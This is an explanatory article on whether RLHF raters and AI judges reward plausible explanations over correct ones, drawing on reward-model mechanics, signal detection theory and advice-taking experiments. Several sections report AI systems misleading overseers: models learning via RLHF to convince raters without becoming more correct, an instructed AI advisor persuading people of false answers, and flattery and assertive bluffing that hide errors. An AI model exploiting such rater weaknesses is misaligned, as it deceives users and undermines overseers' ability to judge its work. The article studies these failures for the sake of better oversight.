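# Whether overseers reward plausible AI explanations over correct ones

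## How an overseer's judgment becomes a training signal

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on judgments of their output. A person or a second model reads an output, often an answer with some reasoning, and scores it or picks the better of two versions. Training then makes outputs like the favoured ones more common. An *overseer* is whoever does the judging, and a *rater* is a human overseer. Overseers cannot always check what they read, so an explanation may earn a good rating because it is right or because it sounds right. Research on how often explanations have one of these qualities without the other includes recent experiments with AI systems and much older work on how people take advice.

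Suppose a rater has three minutes to judge two answers to a question about a story of several thousand words. Answer A quotes two passages and reasons from them to a wrong conclusion in four tidy steps, one of which misidentifies the speaker. Answer B is right, but its only support is a rambling sentence about the wrong scene. The rater doesn't have time to read the story and spends most of the three minutes confirming that A's quotations appear in it. The rater picks A, and the training data records only that A is better than B.

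Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters three minutes to judge an answer and its argument about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That limit is realistic, since Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported deadlines as short as three minutes for people who assessed the chatbot's answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Their guidelines told them to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Google replied that these ratings did not directly affect its models' output and were far from its only means of promoting accuracy. Some of the work has since gone to better qualified people. A Guardian report quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*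 (2025) describes a Google contractor whose team of "super raters" grew from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000. Many of them were former teachers, and a few had doctorates in physics.

### From a rating to a reward

Developers usually turn such choices into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the usual procedure at OpenAI with InstructGPT. They started from a model already trained to imitate answers written by people. The model produced several answers to each prompt, and contractors from a team of 40 ranked them. A second model, the *reward model*, learned from these rankings to give any answer a single score predicting how strongly the contractors would prefer it. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and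 an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the process with new ratings of the improved model.

The ranking step used about 33,000 prompts. The last step used about 31,000, and Ouyang and colleagues collected no human labels for those, so the scores came from the reward model alone. Reward models are used because people are too slow and too expensive to score every answer a model writes during training. But this also means that raters' habits affect the scores of many answers they never saw. If raters tend to prefer answers with quotations, the reward model will learn that quotations predict a high rank and will score such answers highly, even on prompts no rater has looked at.

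RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers it alongside a newer method that rewards answers a machine can check. Overseers' judgments matter most where no such check exists.

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that the word "reward" tends to run together:

- **Correctness** is what the developer really wants. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit.
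- **The human rating** is the verdict of one person, usually with a clock running.
- **The training reward** is the automatic score that stands in for the rating.

In the story, the rater chose A even though B was correct. If enough raters choose the same way, training will reward answers that resemble A.

Mistakes can enter between the rating and the training reward when the reward model predicts raters badly. It might give a high score to repetitive text that any rater would reject, and a rater who sees the text can catch the fault. Errors in the ratings themselves are harder to notice, because even a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would reproduce them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers usually test a reward model by training a language model on it and asking people whether they approve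 of the result. Human approval is then used for both training and testing, so failures in one tend to recur in the other. Wen and colleagues instead checked ratings against independently established answers, and found that RLHF raised approval with barely any gain in correctness.

Ratings can still carry a good deal of information about accuracy. On tasks where an answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for its predecessor GPT-3. Some of that improvement may come from the earlier training stage, in which the model imitated human-written answers, so the figures do not measure the effect of the rankings alone.

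### Correct, plausible, persuasive, faithful

An answer is *correct* when it is true or meets the task's real standard, and an explanation is correct when its steps are true and support the answer. An explanation is *plausible* when it looks right to a particular judge, given that judge's time and knowledge, so a proof may be plausible to a student but not to a mathematician. An explanation is *persuasive* when it changes the judge's verdict. An explanation can look sound without changing the verdict, but many researchers treat "plausible" and "persuasive" as synonyms, as does the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

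*Faithfulness* is a separate property. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), the usual source for the distinction, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning the model actually used to reach its answer.

A simple arithmetic question shows how plausible, persuasive, correct and faithful explanations differ. Suppose a model is asked whether 221 is prime and replies, "Yes, because 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 do not divide it." None of those primes divides 221, but the next one does, since 13 × 17 = 221. A rater in a hurry may still find the reply plausible. If the same rater would have rejected a bare "yes", the list of primes was persuasive too. The reply "No, because 13 × 17 = 221" is correct, but it is unfaithful if the model took its answer only from a user's hint and worked out the factors afterwards.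 "I said yes because 221 looks like a prime" could be a faithful account of a wrong answer, though few raters would find it plausible.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same point in general terms, noting that a model may support its conclusion with a sound argument that it did not use to reach it. A rater can check the product of 13 and 17 by multiplying, but cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Even researchers with access to a model's workings have only indirect tests of faithfulness, and the results vary across tasks and models, according to the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A careful rater can therefore reward correct answers directly, but needs luck or outside help to reward faithful explanations.

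### Two claims about what overseers reward

The worry that overseers favour plausible answers has a weak form and a much stronger one. In the *weak form*, a plausible wrong answer earns more reward than an obviously wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. In the *strong form*, it earns more reward than a correct but less plausible answer, as A did against B.

The weak form requires little more than a rater who sometimes misses errors. It leads to bluffing, because a model that does not know the answer is rewarded more for inventing a good argument than for admitting that it does not know. Under the strong form, training would also push a model away from right answers it already has whenever a wrong one is easier to argue for. An experiment in which explanations make people accept more wrong answers supports the weak form, but it leaves the strong form open unless it also measures how people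 judge right answers with poor explanations.

### Separating discernment from leniency

The most direct measure of a judge's failures is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. But a judge who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero, so we also need the *hit rate*, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, combines the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Every item produces in the judge some inner quantity, which here would be a sense of how right an answer seems. Correct answers produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts whenever the quantity passes a threshold. Performance then depends on how far apart the groups lie and on where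 the threshold sits:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Discriminability*, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. If it is zero, the judge cannot tell correct from incorrect. The *criterion*, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting.

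Suppose a hypothetical judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. When every answer comes with an explanation, the same judge accepts 88% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 52% |
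| Discriminability (d′) | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | −0.61 |
| Accuracy when half the answers are correct | 70% | 68% |

The judge tells right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but it now accepts more of both. Anyone who looked only at accuracy, which fell by two points, might conclude that the explanations did no harm, even though the false positive rate rose by twelve points. Real judges behave this way too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 AI models check answers to questions about images. Adding explanations lowered the models' average accuracy by less than two points, but the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by between 12.5 and 13.8 points.

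Knowing whether d′ or the criterion has changed helps in choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, so improving the inspectors' perception would not fix the problem. Similarly, a rater whose criterion has dropped may need a stricter standard, while a rater with a low d′ needs more time, knowledge or evidence.

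The formulas assume that the inner quantity follows a normal curve with the same spread for correct and wrong answers. Testing this requires graded ratings rather than simple accept-or-reject data. If the assumption fails, d′ will change whenever leniency does, so a difference as small as that between 1.09 and 1.12 should be treated as no change. Experiments also differ in which cases they count. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, computes both rates only over cases in which a person's first decision disagreed with the AI's, so its rates are not directly comparable with those of a rater who has formed no view beforehand.

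### One answer at a time, or two side by side

Overseers may approve or reject a single answer, score it on a scale, or choose the better of two answers, and leniency affects these formats differently.

An approve-or-reject verdict depends on the overseer's threshold for approval. When explanations lower that threshold, wrong answers that would have narrowly failed now pass, so the training data contain approvals that should be rejections. In the example above, a model rewarded for approval gains twelve points on its wrong answers just by attaching explanations to them.

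A rater comparing two answers picks the one that seems more right, so the comparison has no threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov give the expected share of right choices in such comparisons as Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. For the judge in the table, this is 78% without explanations and 79% when both answers have them, so the extra leniency cancels out.

It cancels in the reward model's arithmetic as well. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

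P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. Adding the same bonus to both scores doesn't change the difference between them, so the probability stays the same. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that raters therefore don't need to agree on what deserves a five or a six. Such disagreements do affect ratings on a scale, and another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists differences in calibration between annotators as the main weakness of these ratings.

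All this holds only if the two answers come with similar explanations. Suppose only the wrong answer has one. In the worked example, an explanation moves wrong answers up by 0.30 on the z scale, from −0.25 to 0.05. If this is because the judge rates the explained answer itself more highly, the gap between right and wrong narrows from 1.09 to 0.79, and the judge picks the right answer 71% of the time instead of 78%. If explanations instead make the judge more willing to accept any answer, the comparison does not change. Accept-or-reject data cannot distinguish these two cases. Even at 71%, the strong form fails on average for this judge, who still picks the right answer more often than the explained wrong one. For the strong form to hold, explanations would have to raise acceptance of wrong answers above 80%, the rate for correct answers without explanations.

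Comparing answers side by side may even magnify the effect of style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had AI judges choose between two answers, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly, and in about 9% when they scored each separately from 1 to 7. In another test, both answers followed the instructions equally well, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges' separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing directly. These results show that although comparison removes the effect of a judge's general leniency, it can make the judge more easily swayed by style when only one answer is polished. The judges were four openly available models with 3 to 72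 billion parameters. The experiment included no human judges, so it does not show how far people share this tendency.

Comparisons also don't record whether either answer was right. Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. When both answers are wrong and the rater has to pick one, the more plausible error gets the reward, which is an example of the weak form. If the format allowed it, a rater who spotted both errors could reject both answers.

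## How people weigh advice they cannot check

Psychologists studied people in something like a rater's position long before language models existed. In their standard experiment, the *judge-advisor* task, a participant (the judge) first estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final one. The advisor may be an expert, another participant or a computer program, and usually gives only a number, with no argument for it.

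The change between the judge's two estimates shows how much the advice counted. Researchers express it as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge guesses 400 km, the advisor says 600 km, and the judge settles on 460 km. The judge has moved 60 km out of a possible 200, so the weight given to the advice is 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, which researchers usually record as zero.

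The formula doesn't include the right answer, so it measures only how far the judge moves toward the advice. In the example, the weight of advice is 0.3 whatever the true distance is. If the true distance is 580 km, the move reduced the judge's error from 180 km to 120 km, but if it is 380 km, the same move increased the error from 20 km to 80 km.

The best weight depends on how good the two parties are. Suppose their errors are independent, neither leans systematically high or low, and the typical size of an error is s for the judge and a for the advisor. A judge who gives the advice weight w can then expect a squared error of

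(1 − w)²s² + w²a²

which is smallest when w = s²/(s² + a²). For two equally good parties the best weight is 0.5, which halves the squared error the judge would have made alone. A weight of 0.3 still brings it down to 58%, so underrating an equal costs little. Underrating a better advisor costs more. If the advisor's errors are typically half the size of the judge's, the best weight is 0.8 and would reduce the squared error to 20%, while a weight of 0.3 leaves it at 51%.

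### Why judges discount advice

Judges usually stay closer to their own estimate than they should by this arithmetic. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency *egocentric discounting*. A later meta-analysis combined 346 effect sizes from 129 data sets, with 17,296 participants, and found an average weight on advice of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because studies in which people made little use of advice seem to be missing from the published record.

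The meta-analysis found no sign that the judge's age, gender or culture affected the weight they gave to advice, but the weight did vary with what the judge knew about the advisor. It averaged 0.48 when the description of the advisor suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. The difference between neutral and poor is doubtful, because it was statistically significant in one analysis but the researchers treat the two as equal.

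Information about quality was also the only factor that still predicted the weight when the researchers tested several factors together. They left actual accuracy out of that analysis because they could establish it for only 35% of the effect sizes, but it did predict the weight when they tested it alone. It is therefore safer to conclude that a favourable description makes people listen more, even if the advice is no better, than to conclude, as the researchers did, that perceived accuracy matters and actual accuracy does not. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* reports a small experiment that isolates the effect of the description. Seventeen participants estimated the dates of historical events with help from two advisors that generated their advice in exactly the same way. The instructions described one advisor as always honest and the other as sometimes misleading.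 Even among pieces of advice that participants had rated as honest, the weight was 0.67 for the first advisor and 0.48 for the second.

Researchers disagree about why people discount advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the advisor's. If so, an advisor that supplies reasons, as a language model can, should meet less resistance. Another explanation is that people think they are better than others. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested both and found that neither adequately accounts for the effect. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though the feedback on past accuracy was identical. The thesis chapter suggests that discounting is a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where trusting a dishonest advisor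 can be disastrous. It accepts that participants in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice (Soll and Larrick, 2009).

People can give advice too little weight even when they know how good the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. In the first experiment, participants saw the right answer after every trial. They adjusted to each adviser but still gave their own judgments too much weight, and the resulting loss was especially severe with the better advisers. This loss persisted in the second experiment, where participants also received descriptions of the adviser's abilities and their own.

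### Learning which advisors to trust

People form a view of an advisor quickly. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that a good reputation may then be easier to lose than to gain. But to revise their view sensibly, people need some sign of when the advisor was right.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) tested how seeing the correct answers affects people's choice of advisor. In one of its nine experiments, participants judged whether historical events had happened before or after a given year, with advice from two computerised advisors, one right 80% of the time and the other 59%. After 15 questions with each, they could choose between the two. Participants who had seen the correct answers picked the better advisor 67% of the time, compared with 45% for those who had not, which is not statistically different from chance. In another experiment, participants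 chose between an accurate advisor and one whose advice stayed close to their own estimates. Those with feedback chose the accurate advisor 83% of the time, while those without it chose the two about equally often.

People can develop a slight preference for the more accurate advisor even without feedback. In a simpler task, judging which of two boxes held more dots, participants had 60 trials with each advisor and never learned the right answers. They still chose the more accurate advisor 57% of the time.

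### AI advisors that are always right or always wrong

The advisors in most of these experiments could not argue, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with advisors that could. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and stated how confident they were. They got only about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

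The researchers told the AI advisor which answer to defend and authorised it to lie. Over the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record of being always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. This rate replaces the weight of advice, a measure that requires numerical estimates. The instructions warned that the advisor "may not always be correct".

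In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. The last question was one they had been especially unsure about, and the advisor was wrong about it for half of them. Students switched answers in 95% of cases if the advisor had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched on such uncertain questions by guessing, so the advisor still had some influence after students had seen it make four errors. The conversations did not improve students' accuracy on the last question, which went from 51% to 47%.

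The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback. The track record now made no difference, and the advisor persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the students in the three groups.

The third experiment addressed two weaknesses in this comparison. The first two experiments had used different students at different times, and both had used questions on which people were easily persuaded. This time the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. About half the students saw only a one-line hint stating the advisor's answer, with no conversation.

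| Share who switched to the advisor's answer on the last question | Advisor always right before | Advisor always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, conversation, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure students, conversation, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident students, conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident students, conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Confident students, hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
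| Confident students, hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between the always-wrong advisor (48%) and the always-right one (38%) is small enough to be chance, so it does not show that people preferred the always-wrong one. The same is true of the gap between the two hints without feedback, which is also small enough to be chance. With feedback, the difference between 67% and 21% is far too large to be chance.

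Jones and colleagues fairly describe the 67% and 21% as people learning to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones, but every advisor in this experiment was wrong on the last question, so both figures are also false positive rates. Two thirds of the students who had seen an advisor proved right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice. Feedback reduced mistakes with the unreliable advisor from 48% to 21% and increased them with the reliable one from 38% to 67%. The simple average of the two barely changed, from 43% to 44%. Students had learned which advisor to believe without getting any better at recognising a bad argument. In ordinary use, believing a reliable advisor helps because it is seldom wrong, but this experiment shows the mistakes that result when it is.

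The results without feedback contradict some earlier work. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people estimating historical dates could tell good advisors from poor ones without seeing the correct answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that an absurd date reveals a poor advisor, whereas a choice between two options reveals less, and a model that can talk may explain away an answer that looks odd.

#### Comparison with human advisors

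In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online took advice either from an AI model or from another participant whom the researchers had told what to argue. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When the person receiving advice and the advisor disagreed in their first conversation, before the advisor had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

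The AI's advantage doesn't show that people favour machines as such. The participants did not know in advance which kind of advisor they had, though 94% of those with the AI later identified it correctly. The arguments also differed, and the AI's messages were about four times as long. When defending a true answer, the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations and the AI in 5%. One human advisor, for instance, argued that the helium in a balloon lets it defy gravity. Some of the AI's advantage must come from better arguments, but the experiment does not measure how much.

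Only the AI became more persuasive when it had a good record. On the last question, it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The corresponding figures for human advisors were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Jones and colleagues think that the humans' poor explanations may have cancelled out the trust they gained by being right.

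Trust in the AI started at 83%, which left little room for it to rise. The increase to 90% after four correct answers was not statistically significant in the planned comparison, but an exploratory comparison with a fairer starting point found a gain from 74% to 90%. People's trust in these models generally began high and fell when they saw errors. This fits the older finding that reputations are easier to lose than to gain, but it also means that people who never see the errors have no reason to lower their trust.

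### How much the truth helps

An overseer who cannot look up the answer might still notice that a false position is harder to defend. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant, who could not tell from the AI's record whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

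Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were already confident in their first answer. In the researchers' model, the difference between true and false arguments is about 1 percentage point for someone who was 50% confident and about 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. The difference grows mainly because people who were right were harder to sway when they were more confident. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

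The true answers may have had an advantage because the models argue better for answers they would have given anyway. The models could answer these questions correctly when nobody told them to mislead, so the true answer was also their own. On a question where a model's own answer is wrong, the same tendency would make its arguments for the falsehood more persuasive. The human advisors provide some evidence against this explanation. They persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, and they were no less successful with true answers that they had got wrong at first.

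The third experiment offers some evidence on whether a well-argued wrong answer beats a right answer with poor support, which is the strong form of the worry about plausible answers. Among students without feedback, in the first four rounds, the AI persuaded people of a false answer in 48% of the conversations that began with a disagreement. Hints that stated the true answer without an argument persuaded only 25% of those who had got the question wrong. True answers backed by an argument did much better than either, at 81%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the students and questions differed and nobody saw the two kinds of answer side by side.

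### What successful advisors did

To find out what made advisors persuasive, Jones and colleagues had another AI model label the conversations from all four experiments for 14 features, such as the use of mathematics, appeals to authority and flattery. Flattery was most consistently associated with success. After allowing for the other features, flattering advisors had 1.83 times the odds of persuading someone, which would raise a 67% success rate to about 79%.

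Flattery might be a result of persuasion, since an advisor may compliment people who are already changing their minds. The researchers therefore looked only at the advisor's opening message and adjusted for how the participant had begun the conversation. The association was even stronger, with an odds ratio of 2.49. Only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could settle whether it causes people to change their minds. Flattery is not necessary for persuasion, because GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still highly persuasive although it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for its predecessor GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

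Misleading statements were also associated with success, although the people who checked the labels often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Appeals to authority were associated with failure when the researchers tested them alone. Participants who called themselves knowledgeable about a subject resisted no better than others, while those who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better. Finding more expert raters, the usual remedy, may therefore help less than hoped, at least if their expertise is as modest as that of these participants, only 3% of whose self-ratings were "advanced".

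### From advice-takers to raters

Raters differ from the people in these experiments in ways that mostly make their position worse. Egocentric discounting requires an opinion of one's own, and a rater judging an answer about an unfamiliar medicine may not have one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) studied this situation in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, where participants estimated the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. One group knew which food they were judging and gave a first estimate before seeing five others. The other group saw only a code letter in place of the food's name, along with six estimates. The informed group's average error fell from 91 calories to 76, while the uninformed group finished with an average error of 66. The informed participants kept their first estimate more than half the time, whereas the uninformed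 participants weighted the estimates more evenly.

In a second study, nobody had to give a first estimate, and the gap was the same. Knowing the food was enough to make people favour estimates close to what they already thought. So knowledgeable raters will still discount what they read even if the rating form never asks for their own answer. Raters who know too little to form an opinion will discount it much less.

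The uninformed group did well because it had six independent estimates whose errors partly cancelled. A rater with one explanation has nothing to average it with, and two answers from the same model are likely to share mistakes. Discounting the advice would have given such a rater some protection against a bad answer. The students in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues were close to this position. They had little confidence in their own answer and a single fluent source, and 89% of them switched.

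Those students were also like raters in that they never learned whether they had been right. A rater typically submits a verdict and moves on to the next item, and if the screen hides which model wrote an answer, the rater can't track any model's record. But feedback on a model's record would not necessarily produce better ratings. Training requires raters who can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and a good record mainly encourages them to accept more of both. In the first experiment, the advisor that had always been right succeeded 95% of the time overall and 96% of the time when it was defending a falsehood. In signal detection terms, its record had lowered participants' criterion for accepting its advice, and there was no sign that they could still discriminate between its true and false claims.

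Participants without feedback sometimes resisted false claims in the early conversations, but they trusted the advisor no less at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. This failure would matter a good deal to someone who relies on one assistant for years, but less to a rater, who can do the job by rejecting the bad answer without drawing any conclusion about the model.

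Raters also judge an answer without having to act on it. That might make them careless, though the students in the first three experiments had no money at stake either. It might also make them more perceptive, because people's opinions of an advisor were often more discerning than their use of its advice. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it 61% of the time. In the second, without any feedback, they correctly estimated that the always-right advisor had made fewer false statements than the always-wrong one, although they had followed both equally. That result did not recur in the larger third experiment, but students without feedback did rate the always-wrong advisor as more deceptive and less persuasive. Students gave all these ratings after five conversations with an advisor, whereas a rater who judges a single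 answer after a few minutes has less evidence.

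## Confidence, agreement and polish as stand-ins for accuracy

Raters who know little about a subject and never see the right answer judge by what they can see, such as whether an answer sounds confident, agrees with what the rater or the user already thinks, or is well written and thorough. This is reasonable as long as these qualities tend to accompany accuracy, which they often do. But a model can learn to produce any of them without becoming more accurate, and training rewards it for doing so if raters favor them.

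### Confident advisors

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisors, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks given a 70% chance of rising rose about 70% of the time. The other gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. They thought this advisor knew more, and in the third experiment confidence also affected how many correct calls they thought an advisor had made. Price and Stone attribute this to a *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often.

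*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) summarises experiments from 2007 and 2008 in which Tenney and colleagues came to a different conclusion. Participants read hypothetical eyewitness testimony, and an error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than a hesitant witness's. On this account, people presume that confidence goes with accuracy until they have evidence about a particular speaker, and then they care about how well the two match.

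Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because participants in the eyewitness experiments could easily see who had been right. Participants in Sah and colleagues' own first study could easily see this too. The 184 participants, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. An advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body then named a ten-pound range and claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% confident in it. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after giving their final estimate. The advisor was either right all five times or wrong all five times.

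People rated confident advisors as more credible than unsure ones when the advisors were accurate (4.00 against 3.67 out of 5), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). Confidence had no clear effect on how far people followed the advice. They gave accurate advisors a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54.

The second study, with 377 people, varied participants' access to information about whether the advisor was right. Some got it free, some never got it, and others could buy it for individual photographs, at a price of one lottery ticket each, using the tickets they earned for accuracy.

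| Weight given to the advice | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free feedback | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| No feedback | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Feedback for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap in the top row is small enough to be chance. With free feedback, people weighted advisors by accuracy, giving accurate ones 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Without feedback, accuracy made no difference (0.77 and 0.79), so a wrong estimate from a confident advisor moved people further than a right estimate from an unsure one. That is the strong form, at least for numbers given without an argument. But each participant had only one advisor, so we don't know what people would have done if they had seen both estimates.

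A rater's position is probably closest to the bottom row, since a rater can often check a claim but has to spend time on it. Only 44% of the people who could buy feedback ever did. Out of five opportunities, those with an unsure advisor bought it 1.58 times on average, and those with a confident advisor 0.63 times. The advisor's accuracy had no effect on how often people bought feedback. Among participants who never bought it, the confident advisor's weight was 0.83 and the unsure advisor's 0.42, while among those who did, confidence made no difference. People decided for themselves whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If raters behave like this, they find confident errors persuasive and also check them least.

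Credibility ratings were less sensitive to confidence than behaviour was. Without feedback, confident advisors scored 3.54 and unsure ones 3.20, a modest gap compared with the one in the weights. Participants also rated a confident, accurate advisor much lower without feedback than with it (3.54 against 4.41), yet they followed the advice about as closely in both cases. It is hard to say which measure is the better guide to how a rater would judge, because a rater gives an explicit rating, as in the credibility questions, but rates an answer rather than an advisor.

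### Uncertain advice from advisors who seem to know

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants used advice to forecast uncertain events. Like participants in earlier studies, they thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure". But they did not mind advisors who gave a range of outcomes, stated a probability or called one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisors, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice.

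People also act on such advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 further studies in which 17,615 people made predictions, mostly about sports, and then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people who saw the interval were more likely to follow the forecast, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good or bad, so intervals made poor forecasts more persuasive too.

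The photograph experiments seem to contradict this, because unsure advisors lost influence by stating a probability of about 30%. One possible reason for the difference is that nobody can know a game's score in advance, so an advisor who gives a range looks competent, but someone who has seen a full-length picture of a person might be expected to do better than 30%. Raters often judge answers to settled questions, where a model that admits uncertainty may look ignorant.

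### Assertive and hesitant answers from AI models

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides factual errors from the people who rate AI output. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each text, another marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex the text was. The researchers themselves checked 300 texts for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

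Crowdworkers missed factual errors, more of them in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Despite having fewer errors, they also received the lowest quality ratings.

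This comes close to the strong form, but the comparison is between groups of texts, not between a right and a wrong answer to the same request. Short, cautious texts may also have deserved lower ratings for other reasons. The instruction to be cautious raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and although the researchers left refusals out of the error analysis, the remaining texts may have been less useful too. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across all texts, but Hosking and colleagues point out that either could influence the other, since good answers may strike people as more assertive.

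Their evidence for the weak form, and for the incentive to bluff that comes with it, is more direct. In a separate experiment with 900 texts, they estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less, even though other crowdworkers had noticed them.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same tendency in four datasets used to train reward models. They found that raters penalised hedges, such as "perhaps", but did not reward emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain". They had expected emphatic phrases to be more common in the texts raters chose, but these phrases were slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Plain texts won 9% more often when compared with emphatic ones. Hedged texts lost more often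 to both, by 9% against plain texts and 8% against emphatic ones.

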